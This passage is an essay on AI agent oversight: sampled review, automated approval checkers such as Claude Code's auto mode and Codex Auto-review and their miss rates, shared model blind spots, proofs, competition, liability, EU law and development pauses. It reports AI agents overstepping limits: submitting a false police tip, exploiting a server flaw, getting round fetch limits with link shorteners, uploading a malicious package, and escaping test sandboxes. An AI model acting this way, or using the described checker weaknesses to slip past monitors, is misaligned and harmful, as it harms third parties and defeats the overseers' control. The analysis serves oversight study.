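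The gain depends entirely on the score. If it wrongly rates all ten faulty actions as low-risk, the same reviewers will see an average of 0.02 of them per sample, a fifth of what a random sample would show. The 20 low-risk actions are included to detect this, though it takes 15 such samples to review 300 low-risk actions. Each one reviewed also stands for 475, so a single fault among them raises the estimate a lot.

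Software often does the first reading of large collections of agents' records. A risk report by Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of its internal Claude Code use and monitoring of pull requests among its safeguards. Anthropic's search for the security incidents is the largest example with published numbers, and it shows that a risk score can help or harm a review, depending on how good the score is.

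Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

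If each incident was a single record, a random sample of a million out of the 481 million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Incidents were about 2,500 times as common among the 141,000 records in the first search, which were chosen by risk, but people would still have had to read about 89,000 of those records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three incidents among them. People could not have reliably found the incidents by reading a sample of manageable size, and the only realistic way was to have software screen every record.

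The first search could not have found the fourth incident because Anthropic had wrongly left its record out. The wider search could have a similar gap. Staff could test it by reading a random sample of the 472 million records that the scan didn't flag, but even if they read 3,000 and found no problems, up to 472,000 of the unflagged records could still be faulty. This test would reveal a badly broken filter, but not one that misses a handful of break-ins.

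### Ten weeks to find a false tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and sent it, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

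Anthropic didn't find out about the false tip until 28 September (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

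The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's review played no part in this. A person asked to approve the form could have refused in seconds, and a limit that stopped the model from submitting forms to real websites would have prevented the submission without human review.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes this kind of fault alongside three others. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as "minimal".

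*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of records that began in July with security tests and later expanded to other work. Rijo adds that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the number of records it reviewed. Without both numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate a fault rate or tell whether the next model has a lower one.

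Late discovery also gives a fault time to recur. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If somebody had noticed the May applications when they were sent, there might have been none in August. The White House's AI task force responded by demanding that companies disclose such behaviour immediately. In the Philadelphia case, immediate disclosure would have saved at most nine of the 81 days.

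Damage can also spread to people who have never dealt with the agent. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the four security incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 third parties installed it. Deleting the package from PyPI doesn't remove it from their computers.

In response to what it found, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also tightened the limits with a program that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run and alerts a person, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

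### When a sample is enough

The cost of finding faults late can be estimated. If reviewers read a share f of the jobs and recognise a share r of the faults in them, each fault has a chance of f × r of coming to light. On average, the agent will therefore make

1 / (f × r)

faults by the time somebody catches the first one. With 12% of jobs read and half the faults recognised, that is about 17 faults. At $3,000 each, the owner loses $50,000 before learning that anything is wrong. With 1% of jobs read, it is 200 faults and $600,000.

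The agent's speed isn't in this formula because a faster agent makes its 17 faults sooner and the owner catches one sooner. This holds only if the owner keeps reading 12% of the jobs. If the agents become ten times faster and the owner still reads 48 jobs a day, the share falls to 1.2% and the number of faults before one is caught rises to 167. A sample of fixed size still estimates the fault rate as well as before, but the damage done before discovery grows with output. At eight faults a day, leaving the sample unread for a week adds another 56 faults.

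Sampled review can therefore replace approval only where the owner can tolerate that many faults, because each does little harm or somebody can undo it. If a single fault could cost $10 million, the owner can't tolerate even one.

The faults must also be frequent enough for a sample to show them. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 jobs, and the agents do 400 jobs a day. If reviewers read 12% of the jobs and recognise half the faults they see, they would take more than a year on average to find the first one. By then the owner has probably replaced the model.

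Reviewers also have to find an error before the damage spreads, and how quickly it spreads depends on the action. A wrong figure in a draft report may do no harm until the report goes out at the end of the month, so a weekly sample is soon enough. Money moves faster, so banks reconcile their accounts daily. Strangers can copy a published password within minutes, which is too soon for any sample to catch it.

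An agent that sorts customers' messages into folders meets these conditions fairly well. If it misfiles 2% of them, someone who reads 48 a day will usually notice within a few days, and staff can move the messages. An agent that fills in forms on other people's websites does not, because it may send a harmful form only rarely, its owner can't take the form back, and the damage happens in an office the owner knows nothing about. Few of its tasks are likely to involve writing to the police, so asking a person before it does would add almost no delay.

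## Automated checks in place of the human approver

A program can judge every action before it runs and answer within seconds, which keeps the approval gate but removes most of the latency. Anthropic makes this case for auto mode, in which a second model answers Claude Code's approval requests. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) grants that reviewing every command keeps a human in the loop, but argues that this review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the newest versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, now including Enterprise.

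### How auto mode decides

In the design described in Anthropic's engineering report of March 2026, most actions never reach the second model. Auto mode allows file reads and searches by rule because they can't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can undo through version control. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as one allowing a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

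Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and it usually finds one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if it is running without a user.

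The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the checker. But the checker also lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

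Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second look cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, then in 10,000 actions the full check would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and block 40 harmless ones. The filter alone would stop nine bad ones but block about 850 harmless ones. If users had to review all of those blocked actions, they would again be answering a stream of mostly harmless requests.

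The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Still, Claude actually made these mistakes, so they are a better guide to ordinary work than the commands chosen for the study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode missed 11% of those commands.

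In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", and the agent might overwrite the branch's history, which the user never mentioned. The check is therefore weakest at judging what the user meant, which the user could easily clarify. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test with deliberately vague requests and found that auto mode let through most out-of-scope actions. The paper warns against comparing its figure with the 17%.

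### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious unrequested harm. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the score for deleting rows from a live database, but the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

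Because users mostly chose their own mode, manual approval may look worse than it is. It could also look better than it is, if people turned on auto mode for their longest and riskiest jobs. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The comparison is also limited because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 contain serious harm. If they flag 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and give the systems more to flag, 72 contain serious harm. Auto mode then has a much lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic gives no totals, so outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic could settle the matter by randomly assigning some new users a starting mode and comparing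 the harm per finished task.

### A check at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's version for Codex, called Auto-review, checks fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

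| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have received 720 approval requests instead of three. OpenAI uses a separate agent as the reviewer because the main agent, which is trying to finish the task, may treat an approval gate as another obstacle. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It can't catch harm done inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security or protection against a model that hides its intentions.

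### The checker's own delay and cost

Automated checks also take time. Wu, Chen and colleagues built one called Caper and measured a median delay of 3.2 seconds per decision (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026). Caper's checks cost just under 2 cents for a whole task, whereas a single ten-second human review costs 28 cents in wages.

In the earlier job of 40 one-minute actions, checking every action at that speed would take about two minutes, compared with two hours of waiting for a person. An agent ten times faster would need four minutes for its own work, so the checks would take about a third of the job's total time. With an agent a hundred times faster, they would take 84%, and the owner would have a reason to drop the automated checks as well.

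The Amdahl's-law case for removing oversight is weaker when the checker is a model, because it can get faster along with the agent. Rules also let many actions skip the check. In August Anthropic stopped charging its subscribers for the computing that the check uses, so they can't save money by turning it off.

### Blind spots that the agent and the checker share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as happened with the three people who approved the Revlon payment. If two checks each miss 17% of bad actions, about 3% get past both when their misses are independent, but 17% do when both checks miss the same actions.

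*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding model and a reviewing model from the same family tend to miss the same things because they share a design, training data and a reward signal. A model from another company may help only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

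OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer use the same underlying model, and the company watches for signs that this weakens review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that pull request authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of those on human-written ones. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. This is only mildly reassuring, because the percentages don't account for errors the reviewer misses.

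A checker that reads only a command can also miss harm that depends on the project where the command runs. Suppose a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the project's standard command for this. The command might delete only the build folder in one project, while a faulty script in another makes the same command delete the source code as well.

Caper deals with this by running the command first, in a sandbox without network access, and giving the checking model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed files, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 72% of the time without any check, 63% with auto mode, which the developers ran with other companies'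 models, and 8% with Caper. The same checking model blocked 62% of the harmless versions without the report and 1% with it.

A trial run helps only if the command's effects can stay in the sandbox. Caper can report that a command tried to contact an outside server, but not what the server would have done next.

### How a check makes work for people

A check that blocks or allows a command needs little from people, but an AI reviewer of finished code writes comments that somebody has to read.

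*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot's reviewer, which comments on pull requests while a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. It compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using the tool with 1,902 whose projects didn't, using the same kind of staggered comparison as He and colleagues. After their projects adopted the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

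Contributors caused part of the increase. In the first month people submitted many more pull requests, perhaps because they expected quick feedback. That surge soon faded, and human submissions eventually fell below those in the comparison group, while bot submissions kept rising. With Copilot's review, human pull requests merged slightly faster and bot pull requests merged more slowly. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a software package when a new version appears, and AI agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of all pull requests, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents. Some projects may also have turned on the reviewer because they expected a busy period, in which case part of the 10% increase would have happened anyway.

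Comments also take time to judge, including the wrong ones. OpenAI's 2025 report on its code reviewer puts the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour of later repairs, any comment takes ten minutes to verify, and a false one wastes another 15 minutes. If half the comments are correct, each saves 12.5 minutes on average. If only a fifth are correct, each loses the team ten minutes on average. OpenAI therefore tuned its reviewer to raise fewer doubtful points, and accepted that it would miss some real errors. Asking for a more thorough review can produce more false comments, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed instructions can lead models to report errors in correct code.

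Projects may merge a smaller share of changes when AI reviewers work alone. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Poor AI comments may be part of the reason, but maintainers may also not have looked at changes they didn't want. The lower merge rate may help explain why the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found it no easier to keep up when they used AI review.

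### Proofs that a machine can settle

The checks described so far estimate whether work is correct, but for some work a program can settle the question. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements, including statements about what a program does, together with their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. An agent could write 100,000 lines of proof overnight without anyone having to read them. Somebody should still confirm that the proof doesn't rest on an extra axiom or an unfinished step, both of which Lean can list.

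A person still has to judge whether the agent proved the right statement. Suppose an owner wants a proof that a sorting program works, but the statement to be proved says only that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and Lean would accept the proof. The statement must also require that the output contain exactly the items that went in. Rereading the proof would not reveal this omission, because the proof is correct.

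The statement also has to describe the real program. Amazon's engineers used Lean to prove properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. One such property is that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one that permits it. They proved this for a model of Cedar, so they also run large numbers of random tests to check that the production software behaves like the model. When researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs around 2011, they found errors in all of them. In CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

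Where proofs are available, a person can keep approving the statement as the agent's output grows, because reading the statement and its definitions takes about as long for a 100,000-line proof as for a 100-line one. This is one of the exceptions Liang allowed for in arguing that human effort grows with the size of the task.

But most of what agents do has no such statement. Nobody can prove in Lean that "clean up the PR" covered overwriting the branch's history, because that depends on what the user wanted. An owner could ask for a proof of a narrower claim, for example that a script never writes outside one folder. Even AI review that only estimates correctness needs a written standard to compare the work with. Without one, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

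### Who sets the rules, and who still oversees

Anthropic writes most of auto mode's rules, including a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside, switching off logging or pushing changes straight to the main version of the code. An organisation can edit the block list and name the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the organisation's own bans and requirements for human approval apply before the checking model runs.

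Anthropic also chose the balance between false blocks and misses. A bank might accept far more false blocks to reduce misses from 17% to 6.6%, but a student with a hobby project probably wouldn't. Anthropic sells the agent, supplies the checker, the default rules and most of the published error rates, and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

One reading is that human oversight has moved to other parts of the work. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation supports this reading, because it says the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer of requests to exceed them changes. People still set the rules, answer when the agent gets stuck, and can read the finished change. They have given up a task that most of Anthropic's testers did badly, and they can spend the time on decisions where they have information the agent lacks.

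The other reading is that oversight is gone. A person used to decide whether each action should happen, and now nobody does, because someone who wrote a rule last month hasn't considered today's command. The loss is greater if AI also replaces people in pull request review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes human review as a way to spread knowledge through a team and as the point where a second engineer decides whether to ship a change. An AI reviewer can find bugs without anyone on the team learning how the code works.

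For single commands, the second reading is true, but the loss seems small for people who were approving nearly everything without looking. It is larger for the minority who read carefully, and when the mistake is about what the user meant. Whether oversight has moved depends on whether anyone does the new work, such as reviewing the blocked actions, reading a sample of the allowed ones and changing the rules when they prove wrong. A team that turns on auto mode and never opens its settings leaves those decisions to Anthropic.

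## Who removes the approval step, and what keeps it in place

Many programmers dropped per-action approval before any competitor forced them to. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval requests switched off. About half of active command-line users had standing permissions, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Claude Code still asked for approval by default, so these people had chosen to stop the requests.

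The one-quarter figure counts sessions rather than users, so someone who starts twenty sessions a day counts twenty times. Some of the sessions may also have run in a sandbox, where there was little to damage. Still, people evidently can remove approvals without first losing customers to competitors. The programmer has to sit through every wait, can often change the setting alone, and may not bear the loss if the agent deletes a client's data. The further claim in the argument from competition is that people who drop approval get so much more done that everyone else has to copy them.

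### Whether dropping approval pays

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't describe any adjustment for who chose to use the mode. Suppose the programmers keenest on agents already shipped 25 pull requests a month while their colleagues shipped 20. If they all turn on auto mode, their colleagues don't, and nobody's output changes, auto mode users will still ship 25% more. He et al. avoided this problem by following each developer over time. Developers might also turn on auto mode because they already produce a lot, since someone running six agents on a deadline has more approval requests to avoid.

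Anthropic doesn't say how the other programmers worked either. Presumably some approved commands by hand and others had switched approvals off. Auto mode still includes a check, so the figure doesn't show what a team would gain by having none.

Even if auto mode caused the whole 25% increase in output, that is far smaller than the 31-fold speedup from dropping per-action approval in the earlier 40-action job with a fast agent. The gain is smaller because a programmer's month also includes deciding what to build, reading results and reviewing colleagues' code, which auto mode doesn't speed up. A firm would welcome 25% more output, but competitors could probably survive without it for a year or two.

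Employers sometimes strengthen checks that their programmers are abandoning. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked something in about one Gusto session in ten. Gusto may have done this because the company has more to lose than individual engineers do. The example comes from one of Anthropic's own customer stories, so it doesn't show how often employers do this.

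### Companies and projects that chose differently

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone furthest in removing human review. Newman and colleagues quote a rule from its instructions to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The team relies instead on automated tests of how the finished software behaves.

Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, require human review of every pull request. They cite security and the need for a person to take responsibility. Treude and Baltes report that LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The Rust project accepts code from language models only for non-critical parts, and only if the contributor has arranged it in advance and discloses it.

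Competition doesn't fully explain the difference between StrongDM and Debian, because plenty of companies with commercial rivals still review code, including the one that doubled its output. StrongDM does have rivals, while Debian sells nothing and releases a new stable version only about every two years, so a change that waits three days for a Debian reviewer usually does little harm. Of the documents that Treude and Baltes collected, 44 contain a position on pull requests, and only one of those positions is to abolish both pull requests and human review. Their collection isn't a representative sample, and half of it came from vendors, but abolition is clearly still unusual.

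Many open-source projects have responded to overload by admitting less work:

- Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.
- Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers.
- OpenAI's repository for Codex takes no outside code at all, on the grounds that Codex makes it fairly easy for the company to write the code itself.

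GitHub now lets any project cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders or turn pull requests off. Restriction was the most common response among projects in the collection.

Admitting fewer requests can greatly shorten the queue without removing the approval step. In the earlier example of a reviewer who handles six requests an hour, reducing arrivals from five an hour to three cuts the average time to answer from 60 minutes to 20. Ghostty's maintainers explained that the effort of writing code used to limit careless contributions, and that agents have removed this limit. A vouching rule restores some of the effort needed to contribute.

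Projects that restrict contributions lose good work from strangers, and newcomers lose a way to earn trust. A company could also restrict work by running fewer agents, but it would give up revenue, whereas a volunteer who turns away a stranger's code mostly saves time. Restriction is therefore easiest for organisations that feel the least competitive pressure.

### When competition forces the choice

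Competition can force a firm to drop review when rivals compete on speed or cost, the firm keeps what it saves, and other people bear much of the harm. The effect of who pays for mistakes is easiest to see in numbers. Take the earlier jobs that earn $100 each, where one in fifty contains an error that does $6,000 of damage. A reviewer catches half of these errors at a cost of $15 per job. Leaving out any cost of delay, the firm's average profit per job is:

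| | Firm pays for all the damage | Firm pays for a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| With review | $25 | $73 |
| Without review | −$20 | $76 |

A firm that pays for all the damage its agents cause will keep the reviewer however fast the agents are, but a firm that pays for only a fifth of it makes slightly more profit per job without review, and far more per day. With eight fast agents, that second firm can finish 400 unreviewed jobs a day instead of 48 reviewed ones, which raises its daily profit from about $3,500 to $30,400. Those 400 jobs also do $38,400 of damage to other people. A competitor that keeps its reviewer can't match the firm's price or volume, so it has to drop review too or shrink, even though dropping review leaves people worse off overall.

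Liability law can move a firm from the right-hand column toward the left by making it pay for the harm it does, but often only part of the way. If only one victim in five can find out what went wrong, prove it and collect, the firm is back to paying a fifth of the harm on average, unless courts award more than the damage. A small firm can also go bankrupt before it pays for a very large loss.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. But he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

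US courts can find that a firm failed to take reasonable care by dropping human review, even if the firm argues that every competitor has done the same. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may lag behind what care requires. A firm that replaces a careless human reviewer with a better automated check would have a much stronger defence than the tug owners had.

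A rule that applies to all competitors, as the market access rule applies to brokers, removes the advantage of skipping the safeguard, but it needs real penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's voluntary outside monitoring with bank supervision, arguing that bank regulators are effective only when backed by serious government penalties.

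Amodei thinks competition can also push firms towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that recruits or customers can see. It probably works less well for an internal approval gate, because outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer reads the requests. Amodei also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

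### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, resist over-relying on the system, interpret its output, intervene in its operation, and override or reverse what it does.

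Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output in advance, except under its two-person rule for face matches. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. Article 14 requires oversight to fit the risk and the system's autonomy, so a supervisor with a stop button may be enough for one system but useless for another that does its damage in a second. The article covers only high-risk systems, which excludes most coding agents unless a company uses one for something like ranking its employees.

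These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a company that builds in proper oversight may have costs its rivals avoid. A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early.

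Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

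That safeguard takes much less time than an approval step. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 applications a day under the contract exception and refuses 300 of them. If one in twenty refused applicants asks for a person to review the decision, staff have 15 cases to check, and the other 985 applicants don't wait for anyone. But applicants who don't know about the right, or don't suspect a mistake, won't ask.

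A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a recruiter confirms 450 automated rejections in ten minutes, or one every 1.3 seconds, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the software made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that the agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

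Both laws therefore require more than a yes or no from a person, but regulators can't easily check how much attention that person paid. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules on oversight barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require. Logs of how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed with the machine would help. Without them, a firm under pressure can keep the approval step to satisfy the regulator while cutting the time reviewers have to think.

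### A six-week pause that may cost three days

Competitive pressure against a safeguard also depends on how much the safeguard slows the firm overall, which can be far less than the length of the wait. The clearest recent example is a pause in AI development.

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

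The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that research continues during the pause. Researchers can keep looking for better training methods and use whatever they find in the run that starts in January. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage teaches a model to write code and solve problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland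 and Westover (2026) expect the same two effects to weaken a proposed cap on how good pretraining may get. Once the cap is lifted, a company can catch up quickly by using advances it has already discovered but not yet applied. If everyone had stopped work until January, the pause could have delayed progress by the full six weeks.

The forecasters' model has other debatable assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), who adapted the model in *AI Takeoff*, notes that its computing power grows by a fixed rate of about 180% a year, regardless of progress. In the model, AI systems' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing experiments, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. He split this skill in two and had AI improve only a sixth as fast at judging whether a result will matter in the real world. That moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from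 June 2027 to February 2029. He didn't rerun the six-week pause, but a 20-month shift in the model's dates is a reason not to put much confidence in its figure of two to three days. The claim that most of the pause overlaps with other work is safer.

The pause may cost Anthropic more than this commercially, since its next model could reach customers up to six weeks late. It could also cost less if, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages anyway. Outsiders can't check this.

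A wait at a different step can cause a delay longer than the wait itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will also hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up because the wait recurs with every new model and each model helps to build the next. Each wait adds less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

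| Safeguard | Length | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pause before pretraining | 42 days | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait before each new model does research | 14 days | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| The same, but longer | 60 days | 126 days, to superintelligence |

The delays are measured to different milestones, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain so wide a gap between the first row and the others. If only one company observed the 60-day wait, it could lose four months to its competitors, and Amodei puts the gap between the leading US firms at about that much. On its own, Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.
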